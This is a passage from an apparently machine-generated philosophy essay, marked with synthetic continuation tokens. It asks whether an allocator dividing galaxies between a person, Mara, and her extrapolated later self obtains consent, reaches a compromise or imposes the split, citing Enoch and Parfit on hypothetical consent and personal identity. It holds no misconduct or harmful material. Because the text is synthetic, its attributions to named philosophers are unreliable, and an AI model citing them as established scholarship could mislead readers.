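An allocator who imposes a split on a town has less excuse than a doctor treating an unconscious patient, because the residents are awake and could vote. A dictatorship would still be one even if its policies fit everyone's deepest commitments, and Enoch thinks sovereignty is so important in politics that theories basing a government's authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

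Even a unanimous vote can't include people who aren't born yet. Parfit points out that if it makes sense for children to inherit their parents' commitments, it makes sense for later selves to inherit those of earlier ones. But most people think their parents' promises don't bind them. A town that fixes its split forever binds its residents' grandchildren as the young Russian bound his middle-aged self, except that the grandchildren are undoubtedly different people.

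### When each description fits

Mara's split is consent if she chooses it freely, knows what she doesn't understand, and approves a procedure that others run unchanged. Her consent is clearest for galaxies she already holds and, unless the extension view is correct, weakest for galaxies that will reach a later Mara with different values.

The split is a compromise only if both sides exist and each accepts a real loss. The residents of a town can compromise in this sense. Mara could perhaps compromise with a conscious simulation of her extrapolated self, if both could refuse the split, but not with a prediction of what that self would want.

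If an allocator fixes the split without asking Mara, it is neither consent nor compromise, however well it suits her. Many cases will be mixed. For example, the allocator might require a reserve of at least five galaxies and let Mara decide about the other 995. The allocator would be imposing the minimum, and Mara would be consenting to whatever she chose above it.

Mara's later approval may not make up for failing to ask her now. Enoch makes a similar point about patients. The Christian Scientist might be perfectly happy afterwards that she got the transfusion, but her doctors would still have acted against her deepest commitment by giving it to her. The extrapolated Mara's gratitude is even weaker support than the patient's, because the allocator's procedure may have produced it. An allocator who wants Mara's consent should ask her before the extrapolation, while she can still say no.
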